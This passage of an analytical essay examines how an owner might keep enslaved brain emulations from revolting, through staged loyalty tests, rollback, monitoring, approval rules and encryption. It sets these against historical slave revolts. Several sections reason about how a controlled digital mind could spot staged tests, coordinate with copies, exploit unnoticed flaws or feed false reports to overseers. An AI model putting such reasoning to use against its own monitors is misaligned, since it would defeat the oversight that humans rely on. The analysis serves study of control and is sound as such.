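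Copies who want to revolt together without communicating must also choose the same moment. They could use shared memories to do this. If the original's mother died on 9 March, each copy might guess that the others would pick that date. But the owner can use their similarity too, by starting another copy from a recent snapshot, asking her in a staged test when she would revolt, and getting the same answer. The owner could then pause the group that day or set the workers' clocks to different dates.

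If one copy defects in a test, the owner has to decide what to do about the rest. Hanson asked in 1994 which copies should be punished for the crimes of any one of them. The cautious choice would be to reset or replace all 10,000, but that is 1% of the example firm's workforce, and most of them may have done nothing wrong. Further tests could show whether the defection came from the shared snapshot or from something that happened later to that one copy. If it came from the snapshot, the owner would have to go back to an earlier snapshot or stop using that original.

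### Not knowing whether a chance to rebel is real

Staged tests could also deter revolt, because a worker who finds an open door may suspect that the owner is watching to see if she uses it. Suppose she would gain nine times as much from freedom as she would lose from a failed attempt, and that escape is certain to work if the opportunity is real. She should try only if she thinks the opportunity is less than 90% likely to be staged. If the owner stages 99 opportunities for every real one, and she can't tell them apart, the probability is 99%. She should then try only if she would gain more than 99 times as much from freedom as she would lose from failure.

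Copying makes it easy for an owner to keep workers unsure whether they are being tested. The owner can start 99 test copies from a worker's latest snapshot, and all of them will remember her whole career. Even a worker who remembers five years in the same office cannot tell from her memories whether she is doing the real job or being tested.

The threat of deletion may be weak, however, because a test copy who started an hour ago may feel that she would lose only that hour. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* suggested a way to make workers fear punishment without punishing each one. An owner could raise one emulation in an extremely punishing environment, copy her, and only pretend that the punishments would continue. The owner would have to raise only one emulation this way, but all her copies would remember what the owner had done.

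Using staged tests to deter revolt also makes it harder to test for loyalty. The owner deters workers by making them suspect that any chance to revolt may be staged, but can learn what they would do with a real chance only if they believe it is real. A worker who suspects a test and behaves well has shown only that she is careful. The owner could test copies from a snapshot taken before they had heard of staged tests, but those copies would differ in an important way from the workers who know about them.

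The deterrent would work best against escape and attempts to seize the controls, because a worker has to wait for a chance to do either. It would do less against refusal, because a worker who stops in protest may not care whether the order was staged. It could also make honest workers less useful, since one who sees a colleague copying files to an outside computer might assume it is another test and not report it.

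A careful conspirator would look for opportunities that the owner was unlikely to have staged. Owners can stage only the weaknesses they have thought of, and they would probably fix many of those in the real system. A fault that the engineers do not understand, such as one in a new network cable, would therefore look more real than an unlocked door.

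## Hacking, theft and the people who hold the controls

A worker or someone outside the firm who finds a fault that the engineers do not understand may be able to exploit it. Either could end the owner's sole control of the computer, on which all the other controls depend.

Someone could almost certainly hack an emulation, because it is software running on a computer. According to Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective*, some combinations of inputs and outside events reliably make computers behave in ways their builders did not intend, and such exploits appear to be everywhere in both software and hardware. Engineers can make very small programs more secure. In 2009 a team in Australia proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. An owner could use a program of similar size to control the emulation's off switch. But the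 seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not cover what people do with the program if they have permission to use it.

An emulation's owner can read, copy or delete it without hacking anything. Other people, and the emulations themselves, would first have to get access.

| Who has access | How they get it | Effect on the owner's command |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Through the ordinary controls | None |
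| An outsider | Through a flaw, a stolen password or an insider's help | A stranger can copy, alter or halt the workers |
| An emulation | In the same ways, or through a job that includes access | A worker can use the controls on herself, her colleagues or her guards |

An emulation who reached the controls could cancel a rollback, switch off her own simulated drugs or restore a deleted colleague. Some emulations would probably have access from the start, because the example firm would need people to maintain its software at the speed its workers run. If 100 of them looked for security flaws full time, they would do about 270 years of searching per calendar day. The owner would want them to find flaws before attackers do, but would have to trust them to report everything they found.

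### What a thief could do with one copy

Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole just one copy of an upload could turn it into millions of slaves, hide them, and use torture to make them work. Copying could be quick, since twenty doublings turn one copy into more than a million, but the thief would also need computers to run the copies. At one petabyte per mind, just holding one emulation in fast memory would take more than 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together draw about five megawatts. A thief using today's hardware could therefore hardly hide even one slave.

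This protection would weaken as computers improved, or if thieves could use other people's machines. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while processors are slower. They tentatively favour developing the software in the open because they see some reason to think people can secure the computers, but they say openness may make things worse if they are wrong about that.

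An owner might never notice a theft, because copying an emulation leaves the original in place. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg warns of "undetectable violations such as illicit copying", a phrase Chomanski quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022). Hanson thought people who covertly copied uploads might use cryptography to hide the copies. Chomanski suggests investigators could look for secret laboratories by their energy use. An owner could also tell each group of copies a different harmless falsehood and see which falsehood turned up outside the firm.

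Limits on network traffic would not stop a thief with a key to the building. A technician could carry out a one-petabyte snapshot on nine 122-terabyte drives, which were already on sale in 2025.

Hanson expected free uploads to protect themselves by living in physical bodies, with "skulls" rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke into them or gave the command. Without strong cryptography, they might also be wary of travelling as data. If an enslaved emulation had such a skull, her owner could use the self-destruct command to shut her down. But if she could give the command herself, she would have a way to refuse work permanently, and might win better terms by threatening to use it. An intruder who could trigger the skulls could destroy the whole workforce.

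Self-destructing hardware also protects only the copy inside it. The owner needs snapshots elsewhere to recover from breakdowns and carry out rollbacks, and each place that stores them is another target for thieves.

Stealing emulations would not necessarily help a revolt. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery and the exposure of their secrets. An emulation with this fear might report a suspicious technician, or refuse to escape because she could not tell a rescuer from a thief. However, an emulation who is already a slave has less to lose than the ones Hanson describes, most of whom are free.

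The greater risk to the owner is probably what a thief could learn from the copy. Someone who stole a snapshot of an administrator could test offers on copies of her in staged situations until one agreed to help, then make the same offer to the real administrator. It might also work on many of the owner's other copies of her. An owner who discovered the theft could change every password within minutes, but would have to replace the administrators to protect against an offer designed for their character.

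### What research on brain implants has shown

The closest evidence available today on the security of emulations comes from electronic brain implants. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) defines "brainjacking" as unauthorised control of another person's implant. Deep brain stimulation is a treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other conditions. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. Doctors adjust the pulses wirelessly with an external unit called a programmer, and patients can change the settings within limits their doctors set.

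The crudest attack would be to switch the stimulator off or overstimulate the brain. An attacker who knew more about the patient might be able to cause pain, weaken impulse control, alter emotions, or use rewards to train certain behavior. An owner might want to do the same things to an emulated worker, and an intruder who gained access to the owner's controls would not have to build their own tools.

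In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018), Marin, Singelée and colleagues studied a real device at KU Leuven in Belgium. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers propose scheme to secure brain implants*, they found it relatively easy to work out how a widely used stimulator communicates with its programmer, and found that the devices neither encrypted nor authenticated their messages. The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018) reports that they had the help of the device's programmer, but argued that an attacker could do the same more slowly without it.

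This was a laboratory demonstration. In 2018 Pugh and colleagues knew of no attack on a patient's deep brain stimulator, although others had documented attacks on insulin pumps, pacemakers and brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain to an external device. In February 2026 the law firm Cooley, in *When Thoughts Go Digital*, still described the security vulnerabilities of brain-computer interfaces as theoretical. But few people may be looking for such vulnerabilities. *Mind the gap* notes that most boards that review research on implanted interfaces have no cybersecurity experts.

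The Leuven team's proposed fix shows why it is hard to close a control channel completely. It lets any programming device that touches the patient's skin for a few seconds set up a secret key with the implant. The researchers chose this to give medical staff immediate access in an emergency, according to the abstract that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* reports that American regulators now expect makers to be able to patch a device throughout its life. An owner of emulations would also need a way in to repair faults, recover from crashes and replace lost passwords, and anyone who could impersonate the repair staff might be able to use it.

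Tampering can also be hard to recognise. Some newer stimulators measure brain signals and adjust themselves, and *Transcending the brain* points out that doctors may struggle to tell the effects of hacking from the device's side effects. An owner who gives workers simulated drugs would have the same problem. If a worker became careless, the owner might blame the drug, not realising that an intruder had changed the dose.

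Pugh and colleagues imagine a patient called Carl, who harasses someone after a hacker switches on his brain stimulator and later wonders whether he can be responsible for anything he does. An owner who caught a worker falsifying accounts would have a more practical reason to find out whether she acted on her own grievance or an intruder had altered her. The owner could look for the same grievance in her fellow copies, but resetting all 10,000 of them might still leave an intruder in the system.

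Implants are probably easier to hack than an emulation's computer would be. They run on small batteries and have to work in an emergency room, whereas an owner could keep the computer behind locked doors and spend far more to protect it. But an intruder with full access to that computer could change any part of the emulation's mind or copy all of it, while a hijacked stimulator affects only the brain circuits near its electrodes.

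### Whether an emulation could hide her mind from her owner

The same defences might also protect emulations from their owner. According to Chomanski, Sandberg suggested encrypting the simulation and using tamper-resistant hardware, as well as giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the machines they run on. These measures would make it harder for the owner to read or edit an emulation's mind, but would do much less to stop the owner from switching the emulation off.

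The simplest method is encryption at rest, or storing each snapshot in scrambled form. If a trustee outside the firm held the key, the owner could not start the emulation without the trustee's help. But an ordinary processor must unscramble the emulation to run her, and the owner can then read her state from the computer's memory. Rodrigo Branco, a security researcher at Intel, described this weakness of disk encryption in a 2018 talk reported by Doyle (2018). He also said that attackers who have physical control of a machine "have all the power", and an emulation's owner would normally have that control from the first day.

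Protected processors are designed to remove this weakness. They keep the memory encrypted too, and decrypt data only inside the chip. The chip can also sign a statement about which program it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Cloud companies already rent out such processors to customers who want to hide their data from the host. But in 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access and cheap equipment could defeat versions made by Intel and AMD, and both companies said that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. An emulation would also have to trust the manufacturer, which might sell to her owner.

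Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The answer is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could handle any calculation. In principle, an owner could run a whole emulation this way without being able to read any of its neurons.

The main obstacle is that homomorphic encryption typically makes a calculation on ordinary processors between a thousand and a million times slower, though engineers are building special chips to reduce this. Suppose the owner has enough hardware to run an unencrypted worker at 1,000 times human speed. A thousandfold slowdown would bring her down to human speed, and a millionfold slowdown would make each of her days take about 2.7 calendar years.

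Even if encryption took no extra computing power, the owner could still pause an encrypted emulation, delete her, restore an earlier encrypted snapshot or run a thousand copies of it. Somebody outside would also have to hold the key and decrypt her work, or the work would be useless. She would have no protection from an owner who held the key, and giving it to a trustee instead would mean the owner no longer had sole control.

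Few owners would choose to install protections that limited their own control over an emulation. But the person being scanned might insist on them before agreeing to the scan, and Chomanski mentions that people might contract in advance to protect their emulated lives. An owner who rented computers might also want protected processors, to keep the provider from stealing the emulations. The owner would then hold the key, but the provider could still shut off the power.

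### Why an emulation cannot check her own machine

If an owner tells an emulation that she is running on a protected processor and that nobody can read her thoughts, she has no independent way to check. Everything she sees, including any test result, reaches her through the computer she is trying to test. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the manager of a simulated world to a god. The manager can adjust the psychology of the minds inside, make apparent miracles happen, and change the past by going back to a save point.

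She might ask for the chip's signed statement and check the signature by doing the arithmetic in her head. That would show that a genuine chip had signed the statement, but not that she was running on that chip, since the owner could have obtained the statement from another machine. If she noticed something wrong, the owner could roll her back to before she noticed, correct the mistake and let her try again.

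A friend outside could do better by examining the statement on a computer she trusted and releasing the key to an encrypted snapshot of the emulation only if the chip passed. But she would have to do this before the emulation started running on that chip, and an enslaved emulation's friends are unlikely to get the chance.

This problem would also hamper a revolt. Emulations who believed they had seized the controls could not be sure that the controls were real. They would need an outside ally to confirm it, and would have to trust that the ally's messages were genuine.

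The owner has a milder form of the same problem. Human supervisors watch a million workers through software, and an intruder who controlled that software could make a revolt look like normal work. But supervisors can walk into the machine room, measure how much electricity the computers use, or install a separate recorder that the main system cannot alter.

### The loyalty of guards and administrators

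Because human supervisors react too slowly, most guards and administrators would probably be emulations too. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a "clan". He expects emulations to trust their clans more than people trust their families, and thinks nepotism within clans would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today. Guards copied from the same originals as the workers would be expected to report members of their own clan. Guards from other clans would have less reason to protect the workers, but they might share the workers' grievance if they were slaves too.

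An owner can guard against a disloyal administrator by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action, such as exporting a snapshot. Suppose the firm has 100 administrators, and each has a 1% chance of turning against the owner in a given year. The chance that enough of them will turn to make an export possible depends on the approval rule and on how similar the administrators are.

| Administrators needed to export a snapshot | If all 100 decide independently | If all 100 always decide alike |
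|---|---|---|
| Any one | 63% | 1% |
| Any two together | 26% | 1% |
| Any three together | 8% | 1% |

Administrators copied from one carefully tested original look less likely to include traitors than independent ones, but if the copies turn against the owner, all 100 turn at once, and requiring several approvals won't stop them. In an independent group, the loyal administrators can still resist the few who turn. The owner could reduce the risk further by giving access to fewer people. With ten independent administrators and a rule that any three must agree, the chance that at least three are traitors falls to about one in 9,000.

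The off switch needs a different rule. If three guards had to approve a halt, traitors could block it by withholding approval, and even loyal guards would lose time consulting one another. But if any guard could halt the firm alone, one disloyal guard could stop all work or threaten to. An owner would probably let a single guard halt a few workers but require more approvals to halt everyone. The guards who could halt everyone would then have considerable bargaining power, much like the slave soldiers who seized power from some historical rulers.

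The owner might prefer guards who shared his interests from the start. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because leaders could run faster and put short-lived copies in positions of trust. An owner willing to be scanned could fill the security department with copies of himself. They would know the business and want to protect it. But each would also remember owning the firm, and might not accept that another copy was in charge, or the slower human if he had survived the scan.

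Human owners can keep one control that doesn't depend on loyal emulations, which is a switch that physically cuts the power, has no network connection and is watched by a human guard. An emulation could disable it only by operating a robot or persuading a person to help. However, the switch cannot stop a copy that has already moved to another computer, and someone still has to decide when to use it. If fast emulated managers write all the reports, the guard may see no reason to use it until the revolt is over.

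### Owners who do not act as one

If the owner is an organisation, its shareholders, lenders and managers, and the company that rents it computers, would not always agree. The security department might want to halt the firm when an alarm sounded, while the sales department wanted to finish an order. During a lawsuit or a takeover, two groups of managers might both claim the right to give orders, and the administrators would have to choose whom to obey. Even loyal administrators could then split into opposing groups, without any of them wanting to free the workers.

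Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many emulated firms and cities, with high lobbying costs, although he thinks emulations would try many policies to limit this. Enslaved workers would have no vote in these disputes, but an administrator who expected to lose a struggle for control might offer them better treatment in return for their help, and could use access to the controls to provide it.

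Rival firms would have their own reasons to interfere. Hanson lists lost investment among the harms of mind-theft, and a competitor that stole a trained team would save the cost of training it. The competitor might also encourage sabotage, or promise freedom to workers who escaped. Workers would find it hard to tell whether the promise was genuine, but a few might accept it.

Chomanski would deliberately divide command to protect emulations. He objects to Sandberg's legal and technical safeguards because the imperfect people enforcing them could abuse their power just as the creators could. He proposes that emulations instead earn money and pay competing protection agencies, which they could leave if the service was poor. Emulations kept as slaves, without an income or the right to leave, could not do this. But his objection applies equally to an owner's plan for total control, because imperfect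 people would have to carry that out too.

For the owner's command to remain undivided, all of the following would have to be true:

1. No outsider ever obtains a usable copy, or working access to the controls.
2. No emulation gains such access, through a flaw or through her job.
3. Too few guards and administrators turn disloyal at the same time to get past the rules on approvals.
4. The owner receives accurate reports about the machines and the workers, soon enough to act on them.
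5. The people who make up the owner keep giving consistent orders, through every dispute, sale and change of management.

If each condition had a 99% chance of holding in any year, independently of the others and of earlier years, there would be a 95% chance that all five held for one year and about a 60% chance that they held for ten. These figures are only an illustration. A failure would not necessarily free anyone, since a thief might sell the workers to another slaveholder, and an administrator who seized the controls might keep them working. The fourth condition may be the hardest to check, because an owner who receives false reports may think that the other four still hold.

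## How historical slaveholders prevented revolt, and when they failed

Large revolts were uncommon in most slave societies, even though slaveholders could not pause a worker, restore an earlier version of her or record what she said to herself. An owner of emulations, who could do all three, might therefore expect to prevent revolt altogether. Whether that expectation is justified depends on why revolts were rare and what was different when slaves did revolt.

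### How owners kept slaves from organising

Owners in the American South relied heavily on restricting slaves' movement. A slave who left the plantation needed a written pass. South Carolina set up patrols of armed white men in 1704, and other colonies followed. The patrols stopped slaves on the roads, searched their cabins for weapons and whipped those who had no pass.

A slave who could write could forge a travel pass. In 1836 Frederick Douglass, later a leading abolitionist, wrote passes for himself and several friends who planned to escape from Maryland by boat. Someone informed on them. Douglass threw his own pass into a fire and told a friend to eat his with a biscuit.

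Legislators restricted reading and writing partly to prevent such forgeries and to keep out arguments about freedom. Kentucky never forbade slaves to read, though Lock writes in *Slave Rebellions* that every southern state had done so by 1850. Many of the strictest slave laws followed a scare, and legislators were often banning something that slaves had already used to resist. In September 1739 a slave called Cato and 22 others set out from the Stono River in South Carolina for Spanish Florida, which offered them freedom. According to World History Encyclopedia, the group grew to about 80 and killed 20 white people before the militia dispersed it. The colony responded with the Negro Act of 1740, which restricted slaves' lives much further. South Carolina outlawed the African Methodist Episcopal Church after a conspiracy in 1822, and Virginia banned black people from worshipping without whites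 after a revolt in 1831.

Informers probably stopped more revolts than patrols did. In *From Rebellion to Revolution*, Genovese (1979) quotes Thomas Wentworth Higginson, who commanded former slaves in the Civil War, on their tradition that insurrections "were always betrayed by somebody". In 1800 two slaves warned their owner of a plot led by Gabriel, a blacksmith in Virginia, that might have involved a thousand people. The state bought the informers their freedom. In 1822 Denmark Vesey, a free black man in Charleston, was more careful and left recruitment to a few lieutenants, none of whom knew the entire plan. Two betrayals still exposed it, and the authorities hanged 35 people. The historian Michael Johnson has since argued that the court largely invented Vesey's plot from testimony it obtained by threats and torture. If he is right, the historical record overstates how many revolts informers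 stopped.

It was very hard for conspirators to keep a plan secret while telling enough people to carry it out. Nat Turner told only a handful of people before he began his revolt in Virginia in August 1831, and nobody betrayed him. He and his followers killed about 57 white people, but he had to recruit as he went, never had more than about 80 followers, and lost nearly all of them within two days.

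Owners could also threaten to sell a slave away from her family. Traders made about two-thirds of a million sales across state lines in the decades before the Civil War. The historian Walter Johnson estimates that a quarter of these broke up a first marriage and half broke up a family. A mother who fled alone left her children under her owner's control, which may be one reason most of the slaves who escaped to the North were men.

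Those who revolted could expect a public death. After a rising near New Orleans in 1811, planters displayed the heads of executed rebels on poles along the Mississippi. Slavery and Remembrance's *Slave Ship Mutinies* describes how crews tortured and executed defeated rebels in front of the other captives, and in view of Africans on neighbouring ships. Lock thinks repression in the South "almost guaranteed" further rebellion. However, the historian C. Vann Woodward found no major American revolt after Turner's, so harsher control may have prevented large risings during the remaining three decades of slavery.

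Many owners made concessions too. They gave slaves garden plots and a holiday at Christmas, and some let slaves buy their freedom. Douglass thought the holidays were among the most effective means of preventing insurrection, because they released rebellious feelings that would otherwise have built up. Governments also bargained with maroons, communities of escaped slaves. In Jamaica and Surinam, maroons obtained treaties that let them keep their land and freedom in return for sending back new runaways.

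Slaveholders also recruited soldiers by offering slaves their freedom. When slaves in Surinam revolted in 1772, the Dutch freed about 300 carefully chosen slaves and sent them against the rebels. These Rangers fought better than the colony's white troops. They wanted to earn their freedom, and they could not turn to the rebels, who sometimes spared white prisoners but killed every Ranger they caught. Genovese thinks the Rangers saved the colony until more troops arrived from Europe.

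### How often slaves revolted

The best figures on revolts come from slave ships. Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson (2001), in *The Costs of Coercion*, found that about 8.6% of the slaving ships that returned to Nantes in France had experienced a revolt or an attack from shore. They estimated a rate of 8% to 10% for slaving voyages in general.

Records of individual revolts give a much lower figure. *Resisting Slavery*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that Richardson found 392 shipboard revolts and 93 attacks from the shore in data on more than 27,000 voyages. The revolts amount to about 1.5% of those voyages. But many voyages left poor records, which the 10% estimate is meant to allow for. That estimate also applies mainly to the eighteenth century, when 90% of the known revolts took place.

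Few of these revolts freed anyone for long. In 1729 the captives on the *Clare* drove off the crew and landed on the Gold Coast, but most rebels died on board or were captured by European or African slavers, who often sold them again.

Even failed revolts made voyages more expensive, because the danger led traders to roughly double their crews. Richardson estimates that without resistance, traders would have shipped another 600,000 Africans in the long eighteenth century, and another million over the whole trade. These estimates depend on assumptions about how many more slaves planters would have bought at lower prices, but they are large compared with the 12.5 million people traders did ship. Eltis, in *An Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, agrees that the cost of control greatly reduced the traffic.

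Merchants treated revolt as a business risk. Pearson and Richardson's *Insuring the Transatlantic Slave Trade* describes policies that paid nothing for a revolt unless the losses reached 10% of the value of the ship, its outfit and its cargo. In a 1785 case over a Bristol ship that had lost 55 slaves in a revolt, the court made the insurers pay for those who had been shot or had died of their wounds, but not for those who drowned or starved themselves in despair. Insurance against all risks, including storms and enemy ships, made up about 10% of the cost of a British voyage. Merchants could therefore expect revolts, pay for them and carry on trading. An owner of emulations might likewise absorb the losses from revolts without making revolt impossible.

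Historians disagree about what to count as a slave revolt in the United States. Herbert Aptheker's *American Negro Slave Revolts* (1943) lists about 250 revolts and conspiracies, or about one a year between 1619 and 1865. He counted an incident only if it involved at least ten slaves, their aim was freedom, and contemporaries called it an insurrection or something similar.

In 1988 Aptheker and Woodward argued about this total in The New York Review of Books. In reply to an earlier attack by Woodward, Aptheker wrote that historians now widely accepted his thesis. Woodward quoted Peter Kolchin's judgement that most of the 250 were minor incidents that a few local men put down, or plots that never got started. Genovese also thought Aptheker had overestimated the number of serious insurrections. The critics seem right that few of the incidents were revolts in the ordinary sense. But the true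 number of incidents could be higher than 250 because, as Lock points out, owners hid uprisings to avoid encouraging others.

The share of slaves in the population affected what kind of revolt was possible. In the 1860 census, slaves were 12.6% of the US population (3.95 million of 31.4 million) and 32% of the population of the fifteen slave states, ranging from under 2% in Delaware to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson's 2016 review on Overcoming Bias gave a figure of about 10% for both the Roman Empire and the "US south", but after a commenter objected, he explained that the American figure was for the whole country. He is right that slaves were usually a minority, but in Jamaica and Saint-Domingue they were well over 80% of the population, and these sugar colonies ran for generations with slaves doing nearly all the work.

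### Slow work, sabotage and flight

Most resistance never became a revolt in Aptheker's sense. Lock lists petty theft, arson, strikes and temporary truancy. Slaves also worked slowly, broke tools, pretended to be ill and claimed not to understand instructions. In Buenos Aires in 1805, slaves held a sit-down strike because they believed the government had freed them.

John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimated that more than 50,000 American slaves ran away each year in the period before the Civil War. Most stayed nearby for days or weeks, often to visit family or avoid a punishment, and then came back or were caught. The 1860 census recorded only 803 slaves who had escaped in the previous year and were still missing, so a count of lasting escapes leaves out nearly all of this resistance.

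Slow work is harder to count, because most descriptions of it come from owners who called their slaves lazy. Some of those slaves were resisting, while others were tired, ill or hungry. Everyday resistance did not necessarily make slavery unprofitable. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that southern slave farms were 35% more efficient than northern family farms. Critics have disputed their method, but few economic historians now think cotton planters were losing money. Everyday resistance won slaves small improvements, such as a slower pace or a less brutal overseer, and most owners put up with it.

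Slaves refused work and sabotaged it despite patrols, whips and constant supervision, and they did not need weapons, a leader or a plan. This is the closest historical evidence on whether emulations might do the same.

### The Zanj revolt in Iraq

In the ninth century, landowners near Basra in southern Iraq used large gangs of slaves to clear salty soil from marshland. Many of the slaves came from East Africa, and Arabic writers called them the Zanj. In 869 Ali ibn Muhammad, a free man who had already led an unsuccessful revolt in eastern Arabia, went from gang to gang offering the slaves freedom, property and slaves of their own.

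His revolt was well timed, because between 861 and 870 the Abbasid caliphs' own Turkish soldiers, many of whom had begun as slaves, killed four caliphs. Government troops also had trouble fighting among the canals and reed beds, where horses were of little use. The rebels sacked Basra in 871, built a capital called al-Mukhtara and minted their own coins. In 876 the caliphate had to fight off another army from Iran, which gave the rebels more time.

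The revolt lasted fourteen years. The government began to defeat it when al-Muwaffaq, the caliph's brother, gained firm control of the armies and could concentrate on the south. He brought boats suited to the marshes, besieged the rebel capital, al-Mukhtara, and offered pardons and pay to deserters, whom he then displayed to those still inside. The city fell in 883, and Ali ibn Muhammad died in the fighting.

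Slaves formed a large part of the early army, though some historians, including M. A. Shaban, doubt that most of the rebels were slaves. Merchants, peasants and Bedouin certainly took part too. The revolt could not have lasted so long if the government had been united in 869.

### Saint-Domingue from 1791

Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was France's richest colony. It had nearly half a million slaves, perhaps 40,000 whites and almost as many free people of mixed or African descent, some of whom owned plantations and slaves. In August 1791 slaves from many plantations met in the north to plan a revolt. The leaders included coachmen, who travelled for their work, and drivers, the slaves who supervised the field gangs. Owners had given both groups unusual freedom because their work was useful.

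Within weeks the rebels had burned hundreds of plantations. Whites were already fighting one another over the French Revolution and had refused equal rights to free people of colour. Genovese thinks this refusal invited disaster because it divided property owners when they most needed unity.

Foreign governments then competed for the rebels' help. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who became their most successful general, fought for Spain against France. In 1793 French officials in the colony proclaimed freedom to win over the rebels, and in 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. Toussaint changed sides, fought Spain and Britain, and gradually took control of the colony.

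In 1802 Napoleon sent an army that captured Toussaint. But yellow fever killed most of the French soldiers, and news that France had restored slavery elsewhere revived the fighting. Jean-Jacques Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804. Even this revolt never united all the colony's black population. Some maroons welcomed Napoleon's army, apparently because they wanted no central government.

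### Jamaica in 1831 and 1832

Jamaica had more than 300,000 slaves in 1831, and black people outnumbered whites by about ten to one, according to The New York Review of Books. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had permission to travel between congregations. He read newspaper reports of the British campaign against slavery and came to believe that London had already freed the slaves and the planters were hiding it. He planned a strike after Christmas, in which slaves would refuse to work without wages.

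Genovese describes the same rumour before revolts on Tortola in 1790 and Barbados in 1816. Slaves had learned of the political debate because whites talked freely in front of them, as later testimony in Jamaica showed. Although the rumour was false, the debate gave slaves reason to think that someone powerful might take their side.

The strike soon became a revolt. Up to 60,000 slaves took part, burning estates across the west of the island. Troops, militia and maroons defeated them in about two weeks. The rebels killed 14 white people. About 200 slaves died in the fighting, and the authorities executed more than 300 others, including Sharpe.

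The revolt and the planters' revenge then strengthened the case for abolition in Britain. Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. It took effect the next year, although former slaves had to work for their old owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Historians disagree about how much the revolt contributed, because the Reform Act of 1832 had also removed many of slavery's defenders from Parliament. Still, the revolt probably hastened abolition, even though the planters had won the fighting.

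### The Mamluks in Egypt

The Mamluks were slave soldiers, and their history is the strongest warning to an owner who plans to rely on loyal guards. Dealers bought boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and sold them to rulers in the Middle East. The boys converted to Islam and trained for years in barracks, and their master usually freed them when they finished. Rulers wanted them because they had no family or local allies in Egypt and owed their position to their master.

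Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought a large number of Mamluks, or slave soldiers, in the 1240s. He died in 1249 while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. His Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders, but his heir, Turanshah, began giving their positions to his own men. In May 1250 a group of the Mamluks killed Turanshah. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The training had made the Mamluks loyal to al-Salih and to the comrades they had grown up with, but they did not transfer that loyalty to his son, Turanshah. They also kept slavery going after they took power, buying boys to replace themselves because the sons of Mamluks were usually not eligible for the same careers. Most of the men who killed Turanshah were probably legally free by then, so this was a takeover by men whom slavery had armed and organised rather than a revolt by slaves against their bondage.

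### Conditions that made revolt more likely

Outnumbering whites helped rebels in every sugar colony, but it was not enough by itself. Jamaica's slaves had outnumbered whites for more than a century before the 1831 revolt. In the United States, whites were a majority in every state except South Carolina and Mississippi. Nearly half of all slaves there lived in groups of twenty or fewer, and about a quarter lived on plantations with fifty or more. A potential rebel in the United States therefore had few people to recruit and a large armed population to fight.

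Genovese argues that maroons had a great advantage over leaders of slave revolts, who usually had to risk everything on a single attempt without any practice. Maroons could retreat into difficult terrain, survive a defeat and learn from it. Palmares, a group of maroon settlements in Brazil, lasted for most of the seventeenth century, partly because the Dutch and the Portuguese were fighting each other.

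Knowing how to fight mattered more than having weapons. Cato and many of his followers had apparently been soldiers in the Kingdom of Kongo, and so had many of the rebels in Saint-Domingue. The Mamluks' owners taught them to fight. The leaders also tended to have more freedom of movement than most slaves, either because of their jobs, like the coachmen, or because they had never been slaves, like Ali ibn Muhammad.

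In three of the four cases, divisions among the rulers helped cause the revolt or helped it succeed. In Jamaica, the planters were at odds with London. Outside allies could also be decisive, but they helped slaveholders as well as slaves. Without French troops from Martinique, the Danes would probably have lost the island of St John to the slaves who revolted there in 1733. When slaves seized the American ship *Creole* in 1841, they sailed to the British port of Nassau, where the authorities eventually freed them.

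Shared background made it easier for captives to act together. *A Master's Care and Dilligence Should Never be Over* (Buckwalter) describes how, in the early eighteenth century, the slave captain William Snelgrave worried about a colleague who had bought more than 300 captives from one area, and warned about having "many Negroes of one Town and Language". The captives soon killed the colleague in a revolt. *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) argues that everyone gained from a successful revolt, so each captive was tempted to leave the danger to others. Data from 1750 to 1775 support the paper's prediction that revolts were more common when there were fewer captives, fewer of them were men, and the group was more uniform.

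An owner of emulations could remove some of these conditions, but others would remain, and a few would take a new form.

| Condition | What the owner could remove | What would remain | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The advantage of numbers in a fight, by pausing everyone | Far more workers than human supervisors | One worker could become thousands in minutes |
| Terrain | Hiding places on the firm's own machines | Places outside the owner's reach | A refuge could be any computer able to run a copy |
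| Arms | Physical weapons | Skills that the work requires | Access to the controls would be the main weapon |
| Mobile leaders | Most contact between ordinary workers | Managers and engineers who deal with many people | A leader could send a copy of herself |
| Divided rulers | Very little | Disputes among shareholders, managers and governments | Each side might control some of the same machines |
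| Outside allies | Unmonitored messages, in jobs that need no outside contact | Rival firms, sympathisers and disloyal staff | An ally could free a stolen copy and leave the original behind |
| News and rumours | Most news, for isolated workers | News that reaches workers through customers and colleagues | The owner could invent a whole world of false news |
| Shared background | Some of it, by mixing copies of different originals | A common grievance against the owner | Copies might all make the same decision |
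| Lessons from defeat | Workers' memories of it, by rollback | Records and colleagues outside the rollback | An escaped copy could practise against a model of the firm |
| Time to prepare | Some of it, by slowing or resetting workers | Long projects that need continuous memory | Years of planning could fit into a human weekend |

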